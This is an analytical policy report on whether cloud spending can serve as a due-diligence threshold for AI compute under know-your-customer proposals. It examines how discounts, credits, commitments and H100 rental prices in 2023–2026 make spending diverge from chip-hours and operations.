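# Cloud spending as a measure of compute use when discounts, credits and equity deals change the price

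## Customer checks at cloud providers and the units they could use

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the best-known three, rent out computers over a network. Many companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) models rent their hardware this way, especially AI chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. Since 2021 the US government and a number of researchers have proposed that providers check who their customers are. Several of the proposals call for stricter checks on customers who use more computing, which requires some measure of use. Spending is the easiest measure to obtain, but customers pay very different prices for an hour of the same chip, and some pay with credits or with shares in their own company. How accurately a customer's bill reflects the computing they used therefore depends on how cloud pricing works.

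### Know-your-customer checks

The checks take their name and most of their content from banking. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to verify a client's identity, find out who ultimately owns or controls a client company, monitor the account, and report suspicious activity to the government. The bank examines clients more thoroughly if it judges them riskier. US banks must also report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some clients responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones, which is called structuring and is now a crime. Bank regulators want to track money, which a dollar threshold measures directly, but a regulator of cloud providers would want to track computing, for which dollars would only be a proxy.

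*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made an early and detailed case for extending banks' customer checks to companies that rent out computing. One reason it gave was a gap in export controls. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips remotely. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity because the seller ships nothing to the user; BIS began requiring licences for part of that trade only in November 2026.

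Their other reason was public safety more broadly. Training the most capable models takes a great deal of computing, so the provider is well placed to notice such a project early. It can also intervene. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department that December, Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out that the government cannot stop or change how a chip is used after export, whereas a provider can restrict or shut off a customer's access at any stage.

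Thorough checks on every customer would be hard to justify, because most cloud use probably involves no advanced AI chips and the checks could be expensive. As a comparison from banking, Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They suggest light checks for everybody and comprehensive ones only for customers whose use reaches the scale of a leading AI model. A due diligence tier is a band of customers who get the same depth of identity and purpose checks. The tier unit is the quantity that marks the borders between tiers, whether dollars, hours of chip time or arithmetic operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) extends the idea to an international scheme, in which regulators would inspect providers' customer records and usage logs.

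Scaling the checks to use assumes that danger grows with the amount of computing. Egan and Heim concede that this is not always true. Some specialised models of modest size already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. They argue that a threshold low enough to catch these models would overwhelm the government with reports about harmless work, so they leave them to other safeguards.

### Egan and Heim's threshold in operations

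Egan and Heim chose to define their tiers by the total number of operations a customer's chips perform. They suggested starting at the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023, which only a handful of developers would have reached. (They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train.) They argued that providers could obtain the total fairly easily. A provider bills AI chips by the hour, so it knows how many hours of which chip each customer has rented. It can multiply those hours by the chip's speed to get the number of operations, without looking at the customer's code or data.

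Many contracts state the amount of computing at the outset, so the provider can finish its checks before the work begins. Where use builds up gradually, the provider keeps a running total, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold before passing the checks loses access. The checks might include proof of incorporation, the names of directors, the identity and nationality of the ultimate owners, the general purpose of the computing, and a comparison with government lists of restricted companies. Funding from an unclear source would be a sign of risk.

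Egan and Heim describe most of the difficulties themselves. A running total overstates any single training run because developers also experiment along the way, and total use could be two to four times what the training itself takes. A customer can divide a project among several accounts or providers, which is another form of structuring. Providers could address this by sharing information, but US antitrust law may restrict that. Nobody knows in advance which customers will cross the threshold, but Egan and Heim expect usage to help because they think customers will fall into two groups, with most far below the threshold and a few far above it.

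If they are right, the exact position of the border hardly matters, and a rough unit such as spend would sort customers into tiers nearly as well as a precise one. They based this expectation on the large gaps in computing use between AI systems and the small number of leading developers, but they offered no figures on actual cloud customers.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports when a foreign person used a US provider to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, until the Department revised the figure. In December 2023, Heim and Egan supported this threshold as a starting point. They also wanted lighter monitoring below it, with providers telling the Department every six months how much computing customers in each region had contracted for. A sudden rise in one country's smaller purchases might then reveal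 structuring, in which customers split their purchases to stay below the threshold.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024

The government's own proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed on 29 January 2024. It covers US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own choice of software. The full text, in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would require each provider to run a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect the name, address, email address, telephone number and internet addresses of the customer and its foreign owners, and verify their identities. It would have to keep the records for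 at least two years after the account closed. Customers would be exempt if the provider had verified that they and all their owners were American.

The text's definition of a covered product includes "complimentary or 'trial' offerings", so a foreign customer who pays nothing still needs an identity check. The provider would have to record the "means and source of payment", including card numbers and virtual currency wallets, to help identify the customer, but the amount paid doesn't affect whether the check is required. The identity check therefore has no tier unit and applies to every foreign customer, though providers may adapt their procedures to their size, their products and the risks they see.

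Scale matters only for a second duty, which is to report foreign customers who train large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the deadline as 15 days and notes that the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical definition of such models later. BIS estimates that the rule would directly affect about 25 core providers, and up to almost 2,000 firms if resellers are included.

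The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, complained that the rule's definition of a covered product lacked a coherent scope and that the rule gave too little guidance on what a "risk-based" programme would require. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to the long retention of personal data. It also argued that the reports on model training would force providers to hand over payment details that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy statute, forbids them to disclose without legal process.

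The rule has stayed a proposal, and the trackers show neither a final rule nor a withdrawal. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024), shows no later step. A presidential notice of March 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) records that Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, the legal basis for the reports on model training, on 20 January 2025. The same notice still lists Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, the basis for the identity checks, and does not mention a revocation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 names three planned BIS actions and omits this rule, but it lists only top priorities, so the omission does not show that the Department has dropped the rule.

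### Chip-hours, operations and processing performance

A chip-hour is one AI chip that a customer uses, or has in reserve, for one hour. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers; the usual abbreviation for the kind that AI models rely on is FLOP, for floating-point operation. Chips seldom work at their full rated speed, because they spend time waiting for data or for one another. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that they actually achieve. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) combines these quantities in a formula that providers could use to report each customer's computing twice a year:

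Operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

US export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of binary digits (bits) in each number it handles. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from getting a higher rating merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that 12 million TPP, the licence threshold in the November 2026 export rule, equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, or about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

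TPP measures capacity, which is a rate, while compute volume is the total computation done over a period, such as a month. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the abbreviations FLOP (a total) and FLOP/s (a rate) look alike. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) quotes the November rule as aimed at a "significant volume of computing power", although the rule's threshold is in TPP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls a cluster large-scale if it has the power of thousands of high-end chips, and calls compute use large-scale if it amounts to what thousands of such chips can do over multiple months.

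Executive Order 14110 contained a threshold of each type. It set one at 10^26 operations for a training run and another for reporting clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives as 10^20 operations per second together with fast networking. A cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days at full utilisation, or in 29 days at 40% utilisation, an assumed but not unusual figure. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, so 750 H100s would need more than ten years.

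Spending accumulates over time, so it should be compared with the volume of compute used, measured in chip-hours. A customer who rents 10,000 chips for 100 hours and one who rents 100 chips for 10,000 hours both use a million chip-hours, and at the same hourly price they receive the same bill. Only the first has a cluster big enough to interest a regulator concerned with capacity, and a regulator can't identify that difference from total spending, however accurate the price estimate is.

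### How spend and compute volume come apart

Two equations relate a customer's bill to their computing. The sign Σ means a sum over all the customer's chips and contracts in the period.

Spend = Σ (chip-hours × list price × (1 − discount)) − credits

Compute volume = Σ (chip-hours × chip performance)

List price is the provider's published pay-as-you-go price, and a cloud credit is a balance that customers use instead of cash to pay for cloud services. Chip performance is the number of operations a chip can do in an hour at its rated speed, so the second equation gives the number of operations available to the customer. Multiplying that by utilisation gives the number performed. Chip-hours appear in both equations, but the other terms are commercial in the first and technical in the second, and either set can change without the other changing.

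Take two invented customers who rent the same type of chip from the same provider.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| List price per chip-hour | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Discount | none | 50% |
| Credits | none | $1,000,000 |
| Spend | $4,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Spend per chip-hour | $4.00 | $1.50 |

Customer B received twice as much compute as customer A and paid a quarter less. If the provider required thorough checks for spending above $3.5 million, it would check A thoroughly and B only lightly.

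The last row of the table shows the effective price, which is what a customer gives up per chip-hour after discounts, credits and any equity exchanged. A bill would not show shares given up, but neither customer here has given up any. When the larger user pays the lower effective price, spend ranks the two customers correctly only if the ratio of their volumes is greater than the ratio of their effective prices. B used twice as many chip-hours as A, but A's effective price was 2.7 times B's, so A spent more. With a 20% discount and no credits, B would have paid $6.4 million and correctly ranked first. It would also have ranked first, at $19 million, if it had used ten million chip-hours on its original terms.

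Large differences in compute use still show up in spending when prices differ widely, so much depends on Egan and Heim's guess that customers fall into two groups with very different levels of use. The guess doesn't help with customers near a threshold, where a difference in price can matter more. On A's terms, $3.5 million buys 875,000 chip-hours, and on B's terms it buys 2.25 million.

Even without discounts, equal spending can buy different amounts of computing when customers use different chips. Suppose a newer chip costs $6 an hour instead of $4 and is two and a half times as fast. A customer who spends $4 million on the newer chip gets two thirds more computing than one who spends $4 million on the older chip. A low price per hour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low price per operation, so customers' spending is a comparable measure of compute only if they pay similar effective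 prices per unit of performance.

Still, spending has some practical advantages over the technical units. Every provider, down to the smallest reseller, records what its customers pay. Accountants already audit revenue, and they can compare a customer's invoices with bank receipts without knowing anything about chips. Dollars spent on different chips at different providers can simply be added up, whereas a regulator who counts operations must hold a rating for every chip on the market, decide which bit length to use, and add new models as they appear. Legislators have also found money a convenient measure. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included a dollar figure for training cost alongside its figure for operations.

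A provider that charges for AI chips by the hour has to count the hours to write the bill, so wherever Egan and Heim's account of billing holds, it has records of chip-hours as well as spend. The availability of spending records is therefore a weaker argument for using spend than it first seems. Using spend does mean that the regulator doesn't need a table of chip ratings and that an ordinary auditor can do the work, but it also means that every discount and credit affects the measure.

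## What an hour of the same chip costs, and how that price moves

Providers' list prices for the same chip can differ several times over, which adds to the distortion from discounts and credits. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, is the easiest chip to compare because most AI clouds still rent it and several companies publish an index of its rental price. The largest clouds usually rent H100s in machines of eight, so the price per chip-hour is the machine's hourly price divided by eight.

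### List prices for the H100 in 2026

| Provider | Date | Machine of eight, per hour | Per H100-hour | H100-hours for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure (eastern US) | May 2026 | $98.32 | $12.29 | 814,000 |
| Google Cloud (Iowa) | 24 May 2026 | $88.49 | $11.06 | 904,000 |
| AWS (Virginia) | 20 April 2026 | $55.04 | $6.88 | 1,453,000 |
| Spheron | May 2026 | – | $3.94 | 2,538,000 |
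| GMI Cloud | April 2026 | – | from $2.00 | up to 5,000,000 |

The AWS and Google prices come from Holori's online calculator (*AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, 2026, and *GCP a3-megagpu-8g Price*, 2026), and the Azure price comes from CloudPrice, a price tracker (*Standard_ND96isr_H100_v5*). Spheron, which specialises in renting out graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100, quoted the same Azure price beside its own. The last row comes from another specialist's marketing, GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026).

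Azure's price is 1.8 times that of AWS, 3.1 times Spheron's and 6.1 times GMI Cloud's, though GMI Cloud advertises a starting price, so some of its customers presumably pay more. Wider surveys differ mainly on the lowest price. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found prices from $1.38 to $12.29, a ratio of almost nine, while Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) put the lowest at about $2.20, for a ratio of 5.6. Most sellers' prices are nearer the bottom of the range. The median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers was $3.53 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so the list prices of the three largest clouds are between two and three and a half times the median.

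### What the hourly price includes

Part of the spread exists because customers rent a whole computer along with the chips. Google Cloud's price, for example, covers the processors, memory and local storage as well as the GPUs. One of its eight-H100 machines has 208 virtual processors, 1,872 gigabytes of memory, 6,000 gigabytes of fast storage and a network connection of 800 gigabits per second, according to *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-8g*. The AWS machine has 192 virtual processors and the Azure machine has 96, with similar amounts of memory. Azure has the fewest processors and the highest price, so the bundled hardware can't be the main reason for the gap between these three.

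Within a single provider, the price of a chip also varies with the machine around it. AWS sells capacity blocks, which customers book in advance for a fixed period and pay for up front. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists August 2026 rates for two machines in Ohio, each with eight H200s (an H200 is an H100 with more memory). One costs $5.97 per chip-hour, and the other, which has newer processors and faster connections, costs $6.87, or 15% more.

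Prices also vary by region, but the direction depends on the provider. Cloud Mercato's *Standard_ND96isr_H100_v5 by Microsoft Azure* lists the Azure machine at $98.32 an hour in the eastern United States and $142.56 in eastern Japan, 45% more. At AWS, a capacity block of H100s costs $5.19 per chip-hour in the United States and $4.72 in Tokyo. A regulator correcting spending for region would therefore need a separate correction for each provider.

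Some cloud charges, such as those for paid support and data transfer, don't buy chip time. Azure charges 8.7 cents per gigabyte for data that leaves its cloud, while Spheron charges nothing. At that rate, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out of Azure costs $87,000, as much as 7,000 H100-hours at Azure's list price.

A low list price may also require a minimum term, or be unavailable to most new customers because the provider has no chips left. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that most large specialist clouds want customers to sign for at least a year and prefer two or three. Some of the biggest no longer rent out machines one at a time. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had nothing left.

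### The H100's price since 2023

SemiAnalysis publishes two long series of H100 rental prices. One is a composite index that blends many types of rental into one market price. The other covers one-year contracts, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the range containing the middle half of those contract prices.

| Period | Composite index, per H100-hour | One-year contracts, per H100-hour |
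|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Between late 2023 and October 2025, the composite index fell 57% and the middle of the contract range fell 43%. The price of a one-year contract then rose 38% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35. Most people in the market had expected prices to keep falling, because Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Blackwell, does the same work at a lower cost. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and for image and video generation. Server prices had also jumped along with the price of memory chips, so some operators delayed new clusters. The composite index hardly moved during the same five months, so whether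 the price rose depends on which of the firm's two series is used.

A single provider's prices can also move in opposite directions. AWS cut its list price for H100 machines by 44% from 1 June 2025 (*Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*, 2025). If AWS made no other change before April 2026, its price before the cut was about $12.29 per chip-hour, which is what Azure still charged a year later. The gap between the two clouds therefore seems to come from AWS's cut. The composite index, which gives extra weight to the largest clouds, fell by 16% between that quarter and July, probably in part because of the AWS cut.

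AWS's capacity blocks also became more expensive over the same period. An example on its pricing page works out to $3.93 per H100-hour in March 2025 and $5.19 in August 2026. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* describes one increase, which raised the price of a machine with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. AWS raised prices again on 1 July 2026, by about 20% according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026), and the same machine now costs $47.76 an hour.

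Rents kept rising into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing rises since January of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more than at the start of the year. EconoTimes gives the latest price, $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals at specialist clouds on 16 October 2026, up 4.6% from 30 days earlier.

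### How the rental indexes collect their prices

Each index covers a different part of the market. SemiAnalysis recalculates its composite every hour from prices at large clouds, specialist clouds, marketplaces and resellers, along with its own survey of contract prices. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour. A filter rejects implausible jumps, and if a source is temporarily unavailable, the index uses its last price. SemiAnalysis favors sources whose prices move with the market over static price lists, but its public description omits the weights, so nobody outside the firm can reproduce the result.

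SemiAnalysis estimates the price of one-year contracts by surveying more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month. It checks their answers against actual deals, a few of which it arranged itself. It uses a survey because, it says, most rental volume is under privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. Published on-demand prices are a poor guide to those deals because providers seldom change them; when demand shifts, the share of chips in use changes first. But a survey depends on what participants choose to report, and many of them would benefit if the price appeared higher or lower.

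CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method from July 2026, by contrast uses only published on-demand prices, not reserved or spot prices. It collects them automatically from 15 specialist clouds and marketplaces, gives each quote equal weight and limits any one provider to 25% of the total. It excludes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An outsider could reproduce most of the calculation, but one safeguard might also exclude real price changes. If a provider's average price moves by more than 33% from its last accepted value, the method drops that provider until its price comes within 30% of the median of the others. A provider that cut its price as much as AWS did in 2025 would trigger this rule.

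Another index, from the data company Ornn, uses only completed transactions, which are better evidence than advertised prices. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reported that the exchange operator plans futures that will settle against this index. However, the planned futures track spot prices, meaning prices for immediate rental, which would not include the long contracts that make up most of the volume.

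In May 2026, Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 an hour and then fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's index rose gradually to $2.64. These figures come from *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide that promotes Silicon Data's index. A few weeks earlier, converting a bill into chip-hours would have given noticeably different results depending on the index used. In the two October figures from EconoTimes, the advertised price of $3.53 is 29% higher than the $2.74 for completed rentals. The article doesn't name either index and warns that they measure different things.

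In China, the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market reported on 12 October that a Beijing buyer had bid 88,000 yuan a month per unit of H100s (*H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*). The report gives another chip's price both per unit and per chip-hour, which implies eight chips per unit. If the H100 units are the same size, the bid is about 15 yuan per chip-hour, or a little over $2 at seven yuan to the dollar.

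### Newer chips, and the cloud companies' own

Chips also differ in speed, so a fairer comparison divides the hourly price by rated performance. The table does this for 16-bit arithmetic, using the makers' published speeds. The AWS prices are for capacity blocks in the United States in August 2026. The Google prices are for its own tensor processing units (TPUs) under flex-start, a cheaper scheme, and Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists them per chip.

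| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Rated speed, trillion operations per second | Price per hour for 1,000 trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, smaller-memory version (AWS) | $1.48 | 312 | $4.73 |
| Nvidia H100 (AWS) | $5.19 | 989 | $5.25 |
| Nvidia H200 (AWS) | $5.97 | 989 | $6.04 |
| Nvidia B200 (AWS) | $12.36 | 2,250 | $5.49 |
| Amazon Trainium2 (AWS) | $2.24 | 667 | $3.35 |
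| Google TPU v5p | $2.10 | 459 | $4.58 |
| Google TPU v6e | $1.35 | 918 | $1.47 |

Amazon's Trainium2 costs about a third less per operation than an H100 rented from Amazon. The TPU v6e is cheaper still, but part of that advantage may come from the flex-start scheme. Comparing it with another TPU is safer, and the v6e costs about a third as much per operation as the v5p. A customer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Trainium2 or the v6e can therefore spend less while using more compute.

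The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but costs 15% more, because customers will pay for its larger memory. Rated speed also overstates the performance customers get from some chips, because utilisation varies with the program and programs written for Nvidia's chips need work before they run on other makers' chips.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, used data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to estimate that the operations per second a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years, or grew about 32% a year. They used purchase prices for new chips, and rental prices don't necessarily follow the same trend. At AWS, renting a B200, a Blackwell chip about two years newer than the H100, costs slightly more per operation than renting an H100.

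Outside AWS, the newer B200 has looked like much better value than the H100. SemiAnalysis's composite indexes put the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026 and the H100 at $2.82 in its latest reading. The B200 was 2.3 times as fast for 1.3 times the price, so an operation cost 43% less on it, close to what two years of improvement at 32% a year would give. That advantage may not have lasted. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, noted that the B200's rent on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring, and Andreessen Horowitz's figures show it up 120% since January, against 35% for the H100.

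### What $10 million buys, and the drift of a fixed threshold

The composite index shows how much computing a customer could rent for $10 million at different dates. The last column assumes 40% utilisation.

| Period | Chip | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $10 million | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | H100 | $6.62 | 1.51 million | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | H100 | $3.91 | 2.56 million | 3.6 × 10^24 |
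| March 2026 | H100 | $2.80 | 3.57 million | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| April 2026 | B200 | $3.68 | 2.72 million | 8.8 × 10^24 |

A given sum bought 2.4 times as many H100-hours in March 2026 as in late 2023, and about four times as many operations if the customer switched to B200s. These gains depend heavily on which prices are used. At the middle of the price range for one-year contracts, $10 million bought 3.4 million H100-hours in late 2023 and 4.3 million in March 2026, only about a quarter more. At AWS's capacity-block rates for August 2026, $10 million buys 1.9 million H100-hours or 0.8 million B200-hours, and the H100s provide slightly more operations.

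Suppose a rule written in 2023 put every customer who spends more than $10 million a year into the strictest due diligence tier. At the composite price of that time, $10 million would rent about 170 H100s for a year. By March 2026 it would rent about 410, or enough B200s to match roughly 700 H100s. A company running 300 H100s all year would have been well inside the strict tier in 2023 and outside it in 2026, even though neither the rule nor the company's computing had changed.

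Rising prices have the opposite effect. A customer who keeps 500 H100s running all year on a one-year contract spends $7.4 million at the October 2025 price of $1.70 per chip-hour. If they renew at the March 2026 price of $2.35, they spend $10.3 million, and the provider must now examine them closely although they use no more computing than before. A price cut by one seller can also change what a customer spends on the same computing. A customer with 100 H100s at AWS's list price would have spent about $10.8 million a year before the June 2025 cut and $6.0 million after it.

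A regulator who wants the strict tier to contain only the largest developers might welcome some upward drift in the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold, because leading models use more computing every year. But the drift depends on chip rental prices, which can reverse direction within months, and adjusting the threshold for consumer prices would not track them. Linking the threshold to an index of H100 rental prices would track them more closely, but the regulator would have to defend the choice of index and replace the H100 when customers switched to other chips.

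Even a good index would correct only for the average price. At list prices in spring 2026, $10 million a year would rent 93 H100s at Azure or as many as 570 at GMI Cloud. A customer of the cheapest seller could therefore use about six times as much computing as an Azure customer before reaching the strict tier.

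## Commitments, reservations and spot capacity

Prices also differ between customers of the same provider, because the provider rents out the same machine under several kinds of contract. Most of these contracts offer a lower price to customers who commit for longer, fix their dates in advance or accept interruptions. They can make spending a less accurate measure of computing in three ways. One customer may pay less than another for the same chip-hour. A customer may pay in one month for computing done in later months. A customer may also pay for capacity and leave it unused, so that some of the spending buys no computing.

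The table shows how much purchase terms changed H100 prices at AWS and Google Cloud in 2026. The AWS plan rates are those Holori listed in April for plans with no upfront payment. The capacity-block price is from August, the spot price from June and the two discounted Google prices from September.

| Contract | Price per H100-hour | Below list price | H100-hours for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
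| AWS, on demand | $6.88 | – | 1,453,000 |
| AWS Compute Savings Plan, one year | $5.42 | 21% | 1,846,000 |
| AWS Compute Savings Plan, three years | $5.05 | 27% | 1,979,000 |
| AWS EC2 Instance Savings Plan, one year | $4.33 | 37% | 2,307,000 |
| AWS EC2 Instance Savings Plan, three years | $2.97 | 57% | 3,365,000 |
| AWS capacity block | $5.19 | 25% | 1,926,000 |
| AWS spot (Ohio) | $1.50 | 78% | 6,654,000 |
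| Google Cloud, on demand | $11.06 | – | 904,000 |
| Google Cloud calendar mode | $5.50 | 50% | 1,818,000 |
| Google Cloud flex-start | $5.04 | 54% | 1,984,000 |

A dollar buys 2.3 times as many chip-hours on a three-year AWS plan as it does at the list price, and 4.6 times as many at the spot price.

### Commitments to a level of spending

A committed-use discount gives customers a lower rate for promising to buy a set amount over a term, usually one or three years. AWS's main version is the Savings Plan, in which the customer promises to spend a fixed dollar amount every hour. According to AWS's *Savings Plans FAQs*, AWS charges discounted rates until the hour's use reaches the promised amount, and on-demand rates for anything beyond it. The customer can pay monthly, at least half upfront, or all upfront, and the rate falls as the upfront share rises. AWS accepts returns only within seven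 days, in the same calendar month, and only for plans of $100 an hour or less. At the one-year rate in the table, $100 an hour would cover about 23 H100s. A plan doesn't reserve any machines, so a customer may owe the money even when no chips are available.

Savings Plans cover GPUs. The Compute version applies to any machine in any region, while the EC2 Instance version (EC2 is AWS's service for renting machines) ties the customer to one family of machines in one region for a lower price. AWS advertises savings of up to 66% on the Compute version and 72% on the EC2 Instance version, but these are the maximums across its whole range. For one-year Instance plans on H100s and H200s, AWS's *One Year EC2 Instance Savings Plans are now available* (2025) gives a maximum of 40%, close to Holori's 37%.

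A Compute plan also does not specify which hardware the customer will use. The customer commits only to spending a set number of dollars per hour, so they can move from A100s to H200s halfway through the term without changing the commitment. A provider that recorded only the commitment would know roughly how much the customer would spend but very little about the computing they would do.

Customers with a commitment can end up paying more than those without one. AWS cut its H100 list price by 44% in June 2025, but it says the new plan rates applied only to plans that took effect after 4 June. This suggests that older plans kept their rates. If so, anyone who had recently committed at a discount of less than 44% was then paying more than the new list price.

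Google's nearest equivalent, the flexible commitment, works in much the same way, but Google Cloud's *Committed use discounts (CUDs) for Compute Engine* restricts it to processors, memory and local storage in listed machine types, none of which are GPU machines. The document also gives an example of the distortion caused by idle commitments. A customer commits to $100 an hour for three years and gets 46% off. In an hour when they use machines with a list price of $50, the discounted cost is $27, but they still pay $100, twice the list price, and the unused $73 doesn't carry over.

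### Commitments to particular machines, and reservations

For GPUs, Google sells resource-based commitments, in which the customer agrees to pay for a set amount of specific hardware in one region for one or three years. The discount is up to 55% for most machine types, though it may be lower for a given GPU. Google bills the customer every month whether or not they use the hardware, and doesn't allow cancellation. Because there is no large upfront payment, the timing of bills hardly distorts spending as a measure of compute use, but spending still overstates use when the hardware sits idle.

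Resource-based commitments are easier for a regulator to interpret than commitments to spend a set dollar amount per hour, because they specify the chips. A commitment to 100 GPUs for a year covers 876,000 chip-hours, and the provider knows this when the customer signs. Egan and Heim wanted providers to finish their checks before large projects begin, and these commitments would let them do so. The customer can still rent more chips, so the commitment doesn't cap use.

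AWS has an older contract of this type, the Reserved Instance. Some Reserved Instances come with guaranteed capacity, and customers can resell the standard kind, according to AWS re:Post's *AWS Reserved Instances and Savings Plans*. After a resale, the seller's records may show an upfront payment for machine time that somebody else used.

Customers can also reserve machines without a long commitment, usually without a discount. AWS charges the on-demand rate for these reservations whether or not the machines are running, and lists the unused time separately on the bill. Rojas (2026), in *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000*, calculated the cost of leaving one machine with eight H100s idle over a long weekend. When several accounts share a reservation, the owner pays for the idle time and the others pay only for what they run, so the owner's account can have a substantial bill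 without having done any computing. Google also charges on-demand prices for reserved GPUs without a commitment, according to Google Cloud's *GPU pricing*.

An idle reserved chip still adds chip-hours but performs no operations, so a regulator who multiplies reserved chip-hours by an assumed utilisation will overstate the computing done. An unused Savings Plan, by contrast, reserves no chip, so the customer pays for it without adding chip-hours or operations.

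### Blocks booked for a fixed window

AWS's capacity blocks last from one day to several weeks, and customers can book them up to eight weeks ahead, according to ITPro. AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing* explains that AWS charges the full price within 12 hours of purchase and releases the block if the payment fails. Savings Plans don't reduce the price, and later price changes don't affect blocks already bought.

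The upfront payment appears on the bill for the month of purchase. If the block begins in a later month, that month's bill lists the used and unused hours with no further charge for the machines, apart from any charge for operating-system software. A company that books a large block in late November for use in January will therefore have a high November bill for computing it does in January.

Spending on capacity blocks can also overstate compute use because customers pay for idle time, though a short booking leaves less room for this. In an example from AWS, a customer books four machines for 48 hours and shuts them down an hour early, paying for 192 machine-hours and using 188. If the customer's project had been delayed until after the block ended, the customer would have paid for all 192 and used none.

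The discount on blocks has shrunk. AWS raised block rates by about 15% in October 2026 for chips from the A100 to the B300, according to a German stock-market article, *Amazon-Aktie* (2026). If the full increase applied to H100s, a chip-hour now costs about $5.97 in the United States, which is 13% below the list price, compared with 25% before the increase.

Google's calendar mode works much like a capacity block, and the customer pays for the whole reserved period. Flex-start costs less and charges only for use. The customer waits until Google finds the chips, and the machines then run for at most seven days, according to Google Cloud's *About Flex-start VMs*. In Google Cloud's September prices, an H200 or B200 costs 40% more per hour in calendar mode than under flex-start, while the H100 machine in the table costs 9% more.

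Google Cloud's 2025 documentation on GPU machines excludes H200s and B200s from ordinary pay-as-you-go use. With no pay-as-you-go price for these chips, there is no percentage discount to calculate, and methods that subtract a discount from that price can't be used for them.

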